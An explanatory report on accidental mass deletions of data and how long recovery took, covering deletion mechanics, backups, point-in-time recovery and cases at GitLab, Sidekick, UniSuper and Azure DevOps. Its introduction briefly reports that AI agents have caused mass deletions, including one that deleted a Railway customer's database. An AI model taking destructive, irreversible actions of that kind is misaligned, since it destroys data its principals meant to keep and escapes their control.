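# Mass deletions by scripts and operators and how long recovery took

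## What is deleted, what survives, and how recovery time is measured

Accidental mass deletion is the removal of a large amount of live data that its owner wanted to keep. It can start with an operator typing a command on the wrong machine, a script working through the wrong list, or a bug in a program designed to delete data. Since 2025, AI agents (AI models that run commands and call services by themselves to carry out a task) have also caused mass deletions. Recovery has taken from hours to weeks, and some owners never got all their data back.

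A study of 19 recovery efforts at Google found that the most common user-visible data losses came from software bugs that deleted data or broke the references between records, according to *Data Integrity*, Google's guide to how it protects stored data.

### From one file to a whole account

On Linux, deleting a file removes its name. Once the last name is gone and no running program has the file open, the system frees the space for reuse, according to Debian's *unlink(2)* manual page. The old contents may remain on the disk until something overwrites them, so specialists can sometimes recover a deleted file, though this is unlikely to work on a busy server.

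A database is a set of records that a program such as PostgreSQL manages while many users read and change them. A user can delete rows, or delete the whole database with one command. According to PostgreSQL's *DROP DATABASE*, that command removes the database's catalogue entries and the directory holding its data, and cannot be undone. It fails while anyone else is connected to the database, unless the user adds the word FORCE.

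A database stores its data on a disk volume, which in a cloud service is usually a virtual disk that the customer rents. Amazon Web Services (AWS) customers used to be unable to restore a deleted volume and could only create a new one from a snapshot, according to AWS's *How do I restore my deleted Amazon EBS volume or snapshot?* A snapshot is a saved state of a disk or database at one moment, often stored in the same system as the original. AWS changed this in November 2025, according to its *Recycle Bin adds support for Amazon EBS Volumes* (2025). Deleted volumes can now be kept in a recycle bin for a period the customer chooses, with their permissions and encryption intact, if the customer set up a rule for this beforehand.

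Cloud providers also group these things into containers. Microsoft's Azure has resource groups and Google Cloud has projects. At Atlassian (2022), which makes the work-tracking software Jira, a site is the container for all the products one customer has licensed.

Deleting a container, such as an Azure resource group, also deletes its contents. According to Microsoft's *Azure Resource Manager resource group and resource deletion*, Azure deletes nested items first, then items that manage other items, then the rest. It sends a separate delete request for each item, retries many of the failed requests, and finally checks that each item is gone. Someone with permission to delete the group can delete everything in it, even without permission to delete the individual items. Azure refuses to delete the group while it still contains a lock or backup data.

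Google Cloud treats the deletion of a project as a request to delete every resource tied to its number. This design seems reasonable, since a customer who closes a project generally wants the contents gone and the charges stopped, and a disk left behind would have no owner. But the command looks the same whether the project holds an afternoon's experiment or a company's entire records.

### Hard and soft deletion

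Hard deletion takes effect at once, and the system offers no way to undo it. Soft deletion marks data as deleted and hides it, but keeps it for a set time, called the retention period, so that someone can restore it. "Retention period" also refers to how long a system keeps its backups.

Whether a deleted object can be recovered may depend on how the user deleted it. At Railway, a hosting company, customers who deleted a disk volume through the website could undo the deletion within 48 hours. Deletion through the API, the interface that programs use, was immediate and permanent. In April 2026, a Railway employee explained this to antjanlaban, a customer who had deleted the wrong volume through the API (*Postgress volume lost*, 2026). Railway later announced in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab) that API deletions can now also be undone within 48 hours.

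Soft-deleted data is usually kept for 15 to 60 days. Google sees little reason to keep it longer, because most account hijackings and data damage are discovered within 60 days. When a deleted resource contains other resources, its retention period may not cover everything inside it. An owner can restore a deleted Google Cloud project for 30 days, but according to Google Cloud's *Delete and restore projects*, some services in the project may destroy their data sooner. File storage data may be gone after as little as 7 days.

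### A shop loses its orders at noon

A hypothetical online shop runs its order database on one server and keeps a replica, a live copy that follows every change, on a second server. Every night at 02:00 the shop also makes a backup, a copy of the data at that time, kept for restoring. At noon one day, a clean-up script meant to delete test orders deletes every order.

The replica copies deletions as well as sales, so within seconds it is empty too. Google calls "we have replication" a classic but flawed answer to the question of whether a team has a backup. Last night's backup still holds every order up to 02:00, but none from the morning. The shop's data-loss window, the period before the deletion that the restored copy does not cover, is therefore ten hours.

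Now suppose the script had deleted the database server instead of the orders on it. On AWS's managed database service, a replica in the same region would then become a standalone database with its data in place, according to AWS's *Deleting a DB instance*. The shop could recover from that replica, although it would have been no help when the script deleted the orders. Snapshots that staff made by hand would also remain, as would automatic backups already copied to another region. Automatic backups in the server's own region would be deleted unless the person deleting the server chose to keep them.

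In every version of the story, the shop needs an independent copy, one that the command, account or fault that destroyed the original could not reach. O'Reilly's *Engineering for Data Durability* attributes the value of backups to their logical and physical separation from the live data. Many backups lack that separation. Wiping a volume at Railway also deletes all of its backups, and Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* advises customers to export the database regularly and store the export elsewhere. Its worked example puts the exports in a storage area created in the same project, and it gives storage outside Railway as an alternative. Only storage outside Railway is clearly out of reach of someone with access to the customer's Railway account.

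Changes made after a 02:00 backup can also be recovered. PostgreSQL logs every change to its data files, and staff who save this log somewhere safe can use point-in-time recovery, which restores a database to a chosen moment by replaying the logged changes on top of a full backup. To recover the morning's work, they load the 02:00 backup and replay the log up to just before noon.

There are catches, most of which PostgreSQL's *Continuous Archiving and Point-in-Time Recovery (PITR)* covers:

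- The database sends the log to the archive in completed pieces, normally of 16 megabytes. A quiet shop might take hours to fill one, and if the server dies, the unsent piece dies with it. A setting that forces a new piece every minute or so limits the loss.
- The method restores everything the database server holds, never a selection. Railway therefore builds the restored version beside the running one, and staff can copy across the rows they want.
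- Replay takes time, and it takes longer the older the full backup is.
- Nobody can go back to a moment before the first full backup taken with the log switched on.

Recovery is harder when the deletion is discovered late. If the script had deleted only a few old orders each day, the shop might not have noticed for a month. Railway keeps daily backups for 6 days, weekly ones for a month and monthly ones for three months, so by then only the older, less frequent backups would still contain the missing orders. Staff would also have to merge the recovered orders with a month of new sales. The hardest cases in Google's study were gradual deletions like this, found weeks or months after the bug went live.

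So far the shop has only had to restore, or put saved data back. If someone had deleted its whole cloud account, it would first have to rebuild, or recreate the servers, settings, permissions and links that the data needs to be usable. The shop could not sell anything until it had a database server to load its saved orders, a website configured with the server's address, a working connection to the payment company and staff accounts that can log in. Backups often leave these things out. PostgreSQL's log, for instance, does not record changes to the configuration files, because administrators edit those by hand. Even undoing a soft deletion can leave some rebuilding to do. The owner of a restored Google Cloud project has to link it to a billing account again, and its services can take up to 36 hours to return.

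### Five things to measure

Organisations usually plan for recovery with two targets. AWS's *Disaster Recovery (DR) objectives* defines the recovery time objective as the longest acceptable delay between losing a service and getting it back, and the recovery point objective as the largest acceptable age of the last recoverable copy. *RPO*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, defines the recovery point objective as a point in time to which data must be restored, rather than an amount of time.

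Both are targets set in advance, and a company can meet one and miss the other. Actual results are more useful for comparing real events, but a single "recovery time" leaves out too much, because an outage may end for the first customer days before it ends for the last. BCMpedia's *Recovery Time Objective (RTO)* counts from the disaster itself, including the time before anyone declares one. The recovery times here likewise count from the start of the deletion, with a note of whether they end when some service returns or when all of it does.

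Suppose the shop's script runs for three minutes. At 12:20 an employee sees an empty order list. Staff find last night's backup, load it, check it and reopen the shop at 15:30. The ten-hour window contained 400 orders. Staff re-enter what they can from payment records and confirmation emails, and finish at 18:00 the next day with 380 orders recovered.

| Measure | How to count it | The invented shop |
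|---|---|---|
| Length of the deletion | From the first item deleted to the last | 3 minutes |
| Time until noticed | From the start of the deletion until someone realises that data is missing | 20 minutes |
| First service | From the start until the first affected users can work again | 3.5 hours |
| Full service | From the start until the last affected users can work as before | 30 hours |
| Data never recovered | Whatever is still missing when the work ends | 20 orders |

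The last row differs from the data-loss window because the restored copy lacked 400 orders, but people then re-created most of them from other records. With point-in-time recovery, the copy would have lacked at most an order or two. First service would have come no sooner, since staff would still have had to notice the problem, find the backup and load it, and then run the replay as well. But full service would have followed almost at once, because staff would not have had to spend a day typing in the missing orders.

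### The stages of recovery

Recovery work falls into five stages, and each has cases that show it well.

1. Find a copy that survived, and establish how old it is. GitLab in 2017 and the Sidekick phones in 2009 are the cases here.
2. Rebuild whatever held the data, if that has gone too, as UniSuper in 2024 and Azure DevOps in 2023 illustrate.
3. Restore the data at the scale of the loss, which for Atlassian in 2022 meant hundreds of customers and a service that others were still using.
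4. Check that the restored data is complete and correct, the stage for which *Toy Story 2* is the example.
5. Remake what no copy contains, or accept that it is lost, as in the cases of Kyoto University, the Dallas police and a Swedish television season.

The stages of recovery can overlap. In 2012, a faulty deletion program removed about 600,000 music tracks at Google. Engineers tested the final recovery steps on a sample of restored files while the last backup tapes were still on order. Some tracks had never been backed up to tape, and for part of those, the company had to have users' devices upload the files again.

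Deletions by AI agents come after these older cases. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* covers one in which an agent deleted a Railway customer's database.

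## Finding a copy that survived: GitLab in 2017 and the Sidekick phones in 2009

At GitLab, a company that hosts software projects and the discussions around them, every backup method meant for emergencies failed on the same night in January 2017. GitLab recovered most of its database from a copy that an engineer had made that afternoon for an unrelated test. Owners of Sidekick phones waited longer in October 2009, after a failure damaged both the main database behind the phones and its backup. It was nearly two weeks before Microsoft announced that it had recovered most of the data.

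### The wrong server

GitLab's public service, GitLab.com, ran its database on two servers. db1 served users, and db2 was a replica ready to take over if db1 failed. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) gives a timeline of events in UTC.

At about 17:20 an engineer was preparing to test a way of spreading database queries over several servers. The test was to run in staging, a private copy of the service where engineers try out changes. Staging received a copy of the live database every night at 01:00, but the engineer wanted newer data, so they took a snapshot of the live database by hand and loaded it.

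That evening the load on db1 rose sharply. GitLab suspected spam, and later found that a background job had added to the load by trying to delete a GitLab employee's account and all its data. A troll had reported the employee for abuse, and whoever handled the report had missed the mistake.

By about 23:00 db2 had fallen too far behind db1 to catch up. It copied changes by reading db1's log, and db1 had already discarded parts of the log that db2 still needed. GitLab did not archive the log anywhere, which also ruled out point-in-time recovery. The remaining way to repair db2 was to empty its data directory and copy the whole database from db1 again.

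An engineer emptied db2 and started the copying program, which failed to connect. After the team changed some settings on db1, the program connected but then appeared to hang. It was waiting for db1 to start sending data and prints no message while it waits, but nobody on duty knew that. According to GitLab (2017), in an account published the next day, one engineer had planned to stop work at around 23:00 local time but stayed on because of the replication trouble. This engineer guessed that leftover files on db2 were blocking the copy and tried to delete its data directory again, but ran the command on db1 by mistake. The engineer noticed within a second or two and had stopped the command by 23:27, but only 4.5 of about 300 gigabytes were left.

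Deleting files from db1's disk would not have deleted them from its replica, db2, because replication copies only changes made through the database. Earlier in the evening, GitLab could have switched its users to db2 and lost very little data. But the team had just emptied db2 to repair it.

### Why the backups gave nothing

The engineers looked for backups and asked colleagues for help in the company's Slack chat. GitLab wrote the next day that none of its five backup and replication techniques worked reliably or had ever been set up. The postmortem lists four, probably because it counts the daily database dump and its upload as one method.

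- **The daily dump.** Every 24 hours a program called pg_dump was supposed to write out the contents of the database, for upload to Amazon's S3 storage service. The storage area was empty. GitLab's database ran version 9.6 of PostgreSQL, but the dump ran on a different server, where GitLab's software could not find a database to check the version against and fell back to 9.2. The older program stopped with an error each time. It sent an email about each error, but the emails lacked the authentication that the receiving mail server required, so the server rejected them.
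- **Disk snapshots in Azure.** GitLab rented its servers from Azure, and had switched on disk snapshots for the servers that held its users' code, but not for the database servers. Restoring could also be very slow when the snapshot belonged to a different storage account, and had once taken more than a week.
- **The replica.** It was empty, for the reason above.
- **The nightly snapshot for staging.** This one worked. Linux's disk-management software, LVM, took it, and its purpose was to give engineers realistic data for tests. The latest was almost 24 hours old.

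Some of these faults were connected. GitLab had left disk snapshots off because it assumed that its other backups were sufficient, so when the dumps failed unnoticed, it had no disk snapshots to fall back on. The failure of the dumps probably also went unnoticed for longer than necessary. GitLab deleted old backups automatically, and one engineer suspected that this had removed the older files. A good dump from some weeks earlier would at least have given the team something to load.

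Trying to restore a dump, or even checking its size, would have revealed the problem. Nobody checked because nobody at GitLab was responsible for testing the backups. I think that mattered more than the version mismatch, since faults of that kind eventually turn up in any large system.

### Copying the database back

That left two snapshots, the nightly one and the one the engineer had taken at 17:20. GitLab used the newer one, which reduced the data loss from almost a day's worth to about six hours' worth.

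According to GitLab's account from the next day, the engineers began by backing up the staging data at 00:36. Staging was due for its nightly refresh from the live database at 01:00, and if that job had run as usual, it might have replaced the good copy with a copy of an emptied disk. GitLab does not discuss this risk. At 01:18 the engineers also copied what was left on db1, including its log, to spare storage before replacing it.

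Copying the data was slow because GitLab had put staging on cheap, slow disks in another region and could not move the data to faster ones. The disks delivered about 60 megabits per second, so 300 gigabytes would take about 11 hours without interruption. GitLab said the copying actually took around 18 hours, although its own timeline allows for only about 16.

The staging copy also lacked the webhooks that GitLab's customers had set up, which are automatic messages to other services when something happens in a project. The nightly procedure removed them from staging so that tests would not send real messages to customers' systems. To recover them, the engineers built a second database from the same snapshot without removing the webhooks, then exported the webhook table and loaded it into the restored database.

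The restored database's counters, which number new records in sequence, stood where they had been at 17:20. New issues would have received numbers that GitLab had already given to lost ones, and an old link could have led to the wrong record. To prevent this, the engineers also moved every counter forward by 100,000 before reopening.

GitLab.com came back at 18:14 on 1 February, nearly 19 hours after the deletion. It had lost about 5,000 comments, 700 new user accounts and the database records of about 5,000 projects. The incident log reproduced in The Register's *GitLab.com successfully restores data from a staging server* (2017) lists the lost projects as 4,613 ordinary projects, 74 forks (copies that users make of other people's projects) and 350 imports.

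The code in those projects survived because GitLab stored it on other servers. Staff could use it to re-create many of the missing projects in a basic form, without their issues or merge requests (proposals to add changes to a project). According to the log, they could do this only for projects whose owner's account or group existed before the lost six hours.

Afterwards, GitLab took database snapshots every hour. It decided against relying on safer versions of dangerous commands because they would protect against only one kind of mistake. It also planned to make someone responsible for data durability and to automate its database backup tests. GitLab's current handbook describes a similar test for stored code, in which a program picks a snapshot at random, restores it to a new disk and looks for recent changes.

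### A phone that kept its data on a server

The Sidekick was a phone with a keyboard, popular in the United States for messaging. T-Mobile USA sold it, and Danger, a company Microsoft had bought in 2008, ran its service. In *When the Cloud Fails*, Malik described the phone as almost a "dumb terminal", a device that leaves most of the work to a distant computer. Danger's servers fetched the phone's email and web pages and stored its owner's contacts, calendar and photos.

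The phone also held this data, but only while it had power. The Associated Press article *T-Mobile resumes sale of Sidekicks after data loss* (2009) explained that a Sidekick could lose everything if its battery ran down, and would then download it again from the servers. Normally the owner would hardly notice.

The Sidekick service failed across the country during the night of 1 October 2009. Over the following weekend, some people whose phones had reset found their address books empty. On 10 October T-Mobile told customers that any personal data no longer on their phones had "almost certainly" been lost, and that the chance of getting it back was extremely low. The statement also told them not to remove the battery, reset the phone or let it lose power. The fan site Hiptop3 reprinted the statement in *What Caused the Sidekick Fail?* (2009).

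A phone that had stayed on might now hold the only copy of its owner's data. If it was switched off, it would later try to reload the data from the servers, which had no copy to send. eWeek's *Microsoft, T-Mobile Could Recover Sidekick Data, but Questions Remain* (2009) gave a slightly different reason for keeping phones on, that a phone might try to synchronise with the damaged servers when it restarted. The advice was right in either case, but it came eight days into the outage, too late for people whose batteries had already died.

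Customers could also make a copy that did not depend on Danger. The site Hiptop3 explained how to email contacts, one at a time, to an account they could open on a computer. This also worked for notes, but the site had not yet found a way to save calendars and to-do lists. It also passed on a reader's tip to switch on any old Sidekick in case it still held the owner's contacts.

### Microsoft finds the data

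On 12 October, T-Mobile reported that service was back for virtually every customer and that some of the lost content might be recoverable (Zeman, 2009, *T-Mobile Attempts to Make Amends with Sidekick Customers*). Three days later, Roz Ho, a Microsoft vice-president, wrote that the company had recovered "most, if not all" of the data (Ho, 2009, *Microsoft Confirms Data Recovery for Sidekick Users*).

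Ho attributed the loss to a system failure that had damaged the core database and its backup. Microsoft never described a deletion command, so the Sidekick loss may not have been an accidental deletion. It belongs here because the search for a surviving copy is the same whatever destroyed the original, and Danger's backup turned out not to be independent.

According to accounts at the time, Danger was upgrading its storage network. An anonymous insider claimed that a manager had stopped a six-day backup after two days and ordered the upgrade over the engineers' objections. The blog post *About that data loss at Microsoft/Danger* quotes this claim but treats it as rumour. Hiptop3 had heard that nobody made a backup. Ho's letter mentions neither an upgrade nor Hitachi, which reportedly carried it out, and nothing published since has settled the matter.

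According to Ho's brief account, Microsoft rebuilt the system "component by component", recovering data along the way. Customers eventually got their contacts back as they had stood on 1 October, just before the failure. An old backup would have been more out of date, so the data probably came from the damaged systems or a very recent copy. If so, the most useful thing Danger's staff did in the first days was to leave the remaining data readable.

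Checking took longer than the announcement suggested. On 17 October Microsoft (2009) said it was running its last round of tests, and the next day it apologised for the delay, which it said was due to protecting the integrity of the data. On 20 October Microsoft (2009) released a tool on T-Mobile's website for recovering contacts. Many people had already re-entered some of their contacts by then, so the tool let them keep both sets, merge them, or keep only what was on the phone. Photos, notes and to-do lists were to follow.

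Some customers found nothing to restore, and T-Mobile promised them a $100 gift card, according to IntoMobile's *T-Mobile posts Sidekick contacts recovery instructions* (2009). By 17 November, more than six weeks after the failure, Microsoft had restored most of the missing data and T-Mobile was selling the phone again. But customers were still complaining of missing photos, and a few had received strangers' photos, according to eWeek's *T-Mobile Begins Selling Sidekick Again After Server Outage* (2009). Microsoft does not appear to have announced when the work was complete.

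### How many people lost data

Estimates of the number of users affected range from "very few" to a million. In October eWeek put the total number of Sidekick users at 800,000. In November it wrote that the failure had wiped data from nearly 800,000 phones, apparently reusing the figure for total users. OSnews' *Microsoft Recovers Sidekick Data* put the total number of subscribers at more than a million and said Microsoft had not released the number affected. ABC News' *Sidekick Disaster Shows Data's Not Safe in the 'Cloud'* reported that all one million users had lost the records they stored on the system, but Ho wrote that only a minority had lost data.

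Part of this disagreement may be about which copy people were counting. Everyone could have lost the server copy of their data in the failure, while only those whose phones lost power or were reset also lost the copy on the phone. Microsoft said that only customers who had lost data from the phone itself needed restoration, which fits this reading.

The lawsuits did not lead to a published figure either. The first came within days, and one customer, Maureen Thompson, accused the companies of falsely advertising that they backed up users' data securely, according to ITPro's *Sidekick customers file lawsuits*. The companies agreed to settle, and Mirando (2011) listed the terms on the website Top Class Actions. Sidekick users could download up to 12 free items, such as ringtones and a Pac-Man game. Some of those who had lost data could claim a $35 gift card or a cheque for $17.50. Danger also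 had to write a description of its backup systems for review by a technical expert working for the plaintiffs' lawyers.

Judge James Ware (2010) set the final hearing for 28 March 2011 in *Order Requesting Amended Proposed Order Re*. *Class Asks Court To OK T-Mobile Sidekick Settlement* (Bolado, 2011) reported that the plaintiffs asked the court for final approval in February 2011. Top Class Actions now lists the settlement as closed.

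### Where to look, and in what order

Neither company published an order for checking surviving copies, but the two cases suggest starting with the copies in most danger, then working through the rest from those that are quickest to use to those that take the most work.

1. Stop anything that could destroy another copy. That means the deletion itself, but also scheduled refreshes, synchronisation and the automatic removal of old backups. If users' devices hold data, tell their owners straight away to keep them switched on.
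2. Save what is left of the original, including its logs, before repairing or overwriting anything. At GitLab this meant copying a few gigabytes. At Danger the damaged systems may have been where most of the data came from.
3. Check the replica, which may have escaped a deletion that removed files or a whole server. If it is intact, service can return in minutes.
4. Open the regular backups. A schedule or a settings page shows only that someone intended to make them, so look at the date and size of the newest file and start loading it. GitLab's engineers found files of a few bytes, and then an empty storage area.
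5. List the snapshots of every disk involved, and ask the cloud provider whether it holds copies that customers cannot see.
6. Ask colleagues what they have copied lately, and why. Test systems, half-finished migrations and data exports can all hold a recent copy that appears in no backup plan. So can a computer at someone's home, as Pixar found with Galyn Susman's workstation during the making of *Toy Story 2*.
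7. Turn to the users. Their phones, old devices and sent emails may hold their own part of the data, and programmers usually have a full copy of their code. Collecting these pieces is slow, and each covers only one person's share.
8. Look for related data in other systems from which staff can re-create some of what is missing, as GitLab did with its projects.

A team with enough people can work through several of these at once, and should not necessarily settle for the first copy it finds. Restoring GitLab's nightly snapshot would have lost most of another day of its users' work. Timing a small test transfer from each candidate can help the team choose, because a copy on slow disks can take most of a day to arrive, and an older one on fast disks may let users back in sooner while the newer data follows.

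## Rebuilding a deleted cloud environment: UniSuper in 2024 and Azure DevOps in 2023

In May 2024 Google Cloud deleted the environment that ran many of the systems of UniSuper, an Australian pension fund. UniSuper had backups in several places, but its members could not log in for more than eight days. The deletion had also removed the servers, networks and security settings that the data needed, and staff had to rebuild these before they could make much use of the backups. A year earlier, Microsoft deleted 17 databases that customers in southern Brazil relied on for Azure DevOps, a service that software teams use to store code and plan work, and restored the service the same day.

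### A one-year term nobody had chosen

UniSuper manages retirement savings, mostly for people who work in universities and research. In March 2024 it had more than 647,000 members and over 135 billion Australian dollars invested, according to a UniSuper note for editors (2024). It used to run its systems partly in Azure and partly in two data centres of its own. During the year before the outage, it moved many of these systems to Google Cloud (iTnews, *UniSuper private cloud, secondary systems taken out by "rare" Google Cloud "issues"*, 2024).

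UniSuper already used VMware's software to run its programs in virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software so that many can share one physical server. Google rents out groups of servers with the same VMware software installed through its VMware Engine service, so UniSuper could move its virtual machines there largely unchanged. Google calls each group a private cloud, and UniSuper had several.

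Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024) traces the deletion to early 2023, when Google's operators set up one of the private clouds with an internal tool. This was an exception to the usual process, made because the private cloud had particular requirements for where its capacity was placed. The operators left one input parameter blank, so the system applied a default one-year term and would delete the private cloud when the term ended. Nobody knew about this default at the time.

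Google replaced the tool with an automated process in the last quarter of 2023, but the private cloud kept its one-year term, and the system deleted it when the year ended. Google normally notifies customers before deletions they have requested. UniSuper had not requested this one, so it received no notice. Google said its operators had followed internal control protocols, which suggests that the protocols would not have caught a blank parameter.

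Google did not say what day the term began. A private cloud set up in January or February 2023 should have expired well before May 2024, so either "early 2023" means as late as about the end of April or the deletion happened some time after the term ended.

A deletion that starts this way is hard to interrupt. GitLab's engineer stopped the wrong command within seconds because they were watching it run. At UniSuper, nobody had run a command that night. Google's operators had made their mistake about a year earlier, so staff looking for the cause had no recent change to suspect and undo. On 6 May, five days into the outage, UniSuper told its members that Google was still investigating.

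### How the services came back

*Planning for the unplannable* (Wright, 2025) reports a talk in which Vijay Krishnan, UniSuper's head of information security, said the first alerts came at 2am on 1 May. They came from a system that was still working because UniSuper kept it with a different cloud provider. FST Media's *UniSuper systems back online after ‘unprecedented’ outage* says the outage began on the evening of 1 May, which may be when more members began to notice.

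UniSuper emailed its members at 9.30pm on 2 May, according to Future Campus' *UniSuper blames Google* (2024). iTnews' *UniSuper points finger at Google Cloud for lengthy service outage* reports that, according to members, contact centre staff could not confirm balances or deposits.

The services then returned in stages, which UniSuper's *Outage update* (2024) records day by day:

- **9 May, midday:** members could log in on the website and see their balances and investment performance.
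- **10 May:** they could request lump-sum withdrawals online.
- **13 May:** the mobile app was back, and members could switch investments online again.
- **15 May:** the retirement calculators returned, and with them the last of the services for members.

Some service returned about eight and a half days after the first alert, and full service returned after about two weeks. Even then, UniSuper was still working through a backlog of requests on 17 May, and the balances shown to members did not include transactions it had not yet processed.

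UniSuper had a backlog of requests that members had sent on paper forms and by email during the outage. It backdated their investment switches to take effect as if the systems had been running. It also asked members who had already sent a withdrawal form not to repeat the request online, because staff would treat the second request as a separate one and the member might receive an additional payment.

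UniSuper kept paying pensions on schedule during the outage, and its investment team kept trading, because the investments were hosted with another company. This probably limited the harm more than anything staff did in the first week, since a late account balance is a nuisance but a pensioner may not be able to wait two weeks for a payment.

### What the data needed first

Google describes the recovery as restoring the private cloud, the network and security configurations, the applications, and the data. The private cloud had held hundreds of virtual machines, databases and applications. Neither company has published a timetable of the work, but most of it has to happen in a certain order.

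1. **Servers.** A backup of a virtual machine is a file containing everything on its disk. Until there are physical servers with the right software installed, staff have nowhere to run it.
2. **Networks.** Each machine needs an address, and routes to the other machines, to the company's offices and to outside partners. A backup of a disk does not include these, because they belong to the environment around the machine.
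3. **Security settings.** Firewalls need rules about which machine may talk to which. If the rules are missing, either nothing can connect or too much can, and a pension fund cannot open its website in the second state.
4. **Databases and shared services.** Applications usually fail to start if they cannot reach their database or the system that checks passwords.
5. **Applications.** Staff have to start these in an order that respects their links to one another, and then test them together.

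A member needs all five to check a balance. A fund in UniSuper's position could therefore have every member's records loaded into a database by the third day and still be unable to show members their balances until the following week.

Around 100 UniSuper staff worked on the recovery, along with teams from Google and other suppliers. According to Krishnan, it helped that UniSuper had rehearsed disaster recovery and crisis management. But it had not kept its recovery plan up to date, had never rehearsed a recovery that involved outside companies, and found it hard to work out which skills the team needed. The suppliers were easy to work with. Krishnan said that they set up their own recovery teams and never checked what their contracts required.

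A rebuild also depends on staff who remember how the systems fitted together, especially when the company has let its recovery plan go out of date. The Finance Sector Union said that UniSuper had decided the week before to outsource roles in the unit that was now trying to repair the systems. The union was campaigning against outsourcing, and nobody has shown that the decision slowed the work.

### Where UniSuper's copies were

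The public explanation changed several times in May 2024. On 7 May Google blamed a misconfiguration that had triggered an unknown software bug. Google told iTnews that the bug had affected UniSuper's "secondary systems", but the version UniSuper sent to its members did not include the word "secondary". The next day the chief executives of UniSuper and Google Cloud, Peter Chun and Thomas Kurian, issued a joint statement. Press accounts followed, including ITPro's *‘Multi-cloud all the way’* and The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra*. Google published its own report on 24 May.

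| Account | What Google deleted | Which backups survived |
|---|---|---|
| Joint statement, 8 May 2024 (UniSuper) | A private cloud subscription, with loss "across both" of two geographies | Backups with an additional service provider |
| ITPro, May 2024 | The private cloud account, "complete with backups" | None at Google |
| The Pragmatic Engineer, May 2024 | All of UniSuper's data at Google | Only the backup with another provider |
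| Google's report, 24 May 2024 (Google Cloud) | One of several private clouds, across two zones of one region | Backups in Google's storage service, in the same region |
| Krishnan's talk, 2025 (Wright) | UniSuper's accounts | Backups with Google and with two other providers |

Part of the disagreement is probably about terminology. A region in Google's cloud is a broad location, and a zone is a separate site within it. Google Cloud's *Creating a VMware Engine stretched private cloud* describes a product that spreads one private cloud over two zones, with a third as a witness, so that the cloud keeps running if one zone fails. Google has not said that UniSuper used this product, but a private cloud "across two zones" fits the description. If so, the two "geographies" were two sites in one region. Both were part of the same private cloud, so one deletion removed both, just as deleting a row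 from a database also deletes it from the replicas.

UniSuper has never withdrawn the phrase "two geographies". It has added a note above the joint statement referring readers to Google's report, which UniSuper describes as building on and clarifying the statement.

Google's report is more believable about the backups than the early press accounts. Google had an interest in making the incident look small, but Krishnan confirmed in 2025 that UniSuper had kept backups of its core systems with Google as well as elsewhere. So the claim that only a copy outside Google saved the fund is wrong, or at least unproven. This deletion didn't affect the backups in Google's storage service because they were outside the private cloud. If the whole account had been deleted, those backups might have been lost too, and UniSuper would have needed its copies with other providers.

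It remains unclear which copies the teams used. Google credited the backups in its own storage and "third party backup software", which could have saved its files anywhere. The joint statement credited the additional provider. UniSuper's *What we have learned from our systems outage* (2025), written after an outside audit, called the fund's "multi-cloud" backups crucial for restoring both backup images and transaction data. The teams may have taken different data from different places, but neither company has said so.

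It is unclear whether any data was lost. In the joint statement, the chief executives said that the backups had "minimised data loss", which suggests that some was lost. In 2025 UniSuper wrote that no member data had been lost or even at risk. The earlier wording may have been caution while the restoration was unfinished, or the fund may have lost data that did not concern members, such as system logs. UniSuper's expectations did improve during the recovery. On 6 May it planned to show balances as of 29 April, but when members logged in on 9 May, they saw that day's balances.

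### The clean-up job in Brazil

Azure DevOps divides its customers among scale units, each with its own web servers and databases. On 24 May 2023 the unit in southern Brazil went down at 12:10 UTC and came back at 22:31, an outage of 10 hours and 21 minutes. *Microsoft Azure outage in Brazil caused by typo* (Data Center Dynamics) quotes at length from the postmortem by Eric Mattingly, a software engineering manager at Microsoft.

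Microsoft's engineers sometimes take a snapshot of a live database to investigate a customer's problem or test an improvement, and a daily job deletes the old ones. In 2023 Microsoft updated the code of Azure DevOps to use a newer set of commands for managing Azure. The update was large and mostly mechanical, replacing old commands with their modern equivalents. In the clean-up job, someone replaced the command for deleting a database with the command for deleting the server that hosts it.

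On Azure, this kind of server is a container for databases, and the snapshot was on the same server as the production databases. When the job tried to remove one old snapshot, it also deleted all 17 production databases.

Like the blank parameter at Google, the typo did nothing at first. Microsoft ran the new code on its internal systems before giving it to customers, but those systems, unlike the ones in Brazil, had no snapshot old enough for the job to delete. Steve Jones, a database editor, wrote in Voice of the DBA's *Large PRs are Bad* (2023) that reviewers tend to skim a very long code change and that Microsoft had few tests for this part of the code. A test that created a snapshot and backdated it would have exposed the mistake in minutes. Microsoft has since added a test that deletes a snapshot database on real Azure resources, according to WinBuzzer's *Major Microsoft Azure Outage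 in Brazil Caused by Typo* (2023), and it now puts snapshots on separate servers from live databases.

Microsoft detected the outage within 20 minutes. In *Major Microsoft Azure outage was caused by a simple typo*, Hale noted from the event log that Microsoft didn't identify the root cause until 16:04, almost four hours after the outage began. Microsoft lost no data, but several things delayed recovery.

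Customers of Azure's database service cannot restore a deleted server themselves. The Azure DevOps team, although part of Microsoft, had the same restriction and had to call in the engineers who run the service, which took about an hour.

The databases had a mix of backup types because Microsoft had created some of them before it offered backups that are spread over several zones and also kept in a second region. As a result, staff had to copy some databases to the paired region, which added several hours to the recovery.

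Techzine's *Typo caused hours-long Microsoft Azure DevOps outage* reports that customers still could not use the service after the databases came back. The program that handles requests on each web server kept restarting. Each restart set off a warm-up task of about 90 minutes, during which the server failed its health check. The load balancer, which distributes customers' requests, sends nothing to a server that fails this check. The servers finished warming up at different times, so the first one or two received all the traffic, became overloaded and had to warm up again.

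Microsoft broke the cycle by blocking every customer until all the web servers had warmed up, then gradually let customers back in. To customers in Brazil, the service must have looked worse just before it recovered.

### Why one took hours and the other two weeks

The two deletions differed most in how much of the system around the data they removed. In Brazil, the web servers, network, program code and security settings survived. Staff had to restore 17 databases to the locations the rest of the service used, then fix problems the interruption had caused on the web servers. UniSuper also still had its data, but Google had deleted the cloud environment its systems ran in.

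UniSuper also had more kinds of things to recover. Its hundreds of virtual machines ran many different applications, and it had no second working copy of the whole environment. The databases in Brazil, by contrast, all served one product, which Microsoft had built and also ran in other regions, so engineers who were unsure how part of the Brazilian unit should look could compare it with a working one.

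FST Media observed that UniSuper did not seem to have a complete backup environment outside Google, ready to take over. Such a standby would have cost money every month for servers, a network and someone to keep them up to date. The fund did pay for duplication, but the duplicate was part of the same private cloud that Google deleted. If the duplicate had been in a separate private cloud with its own term, UniSuper might have been back within a day.

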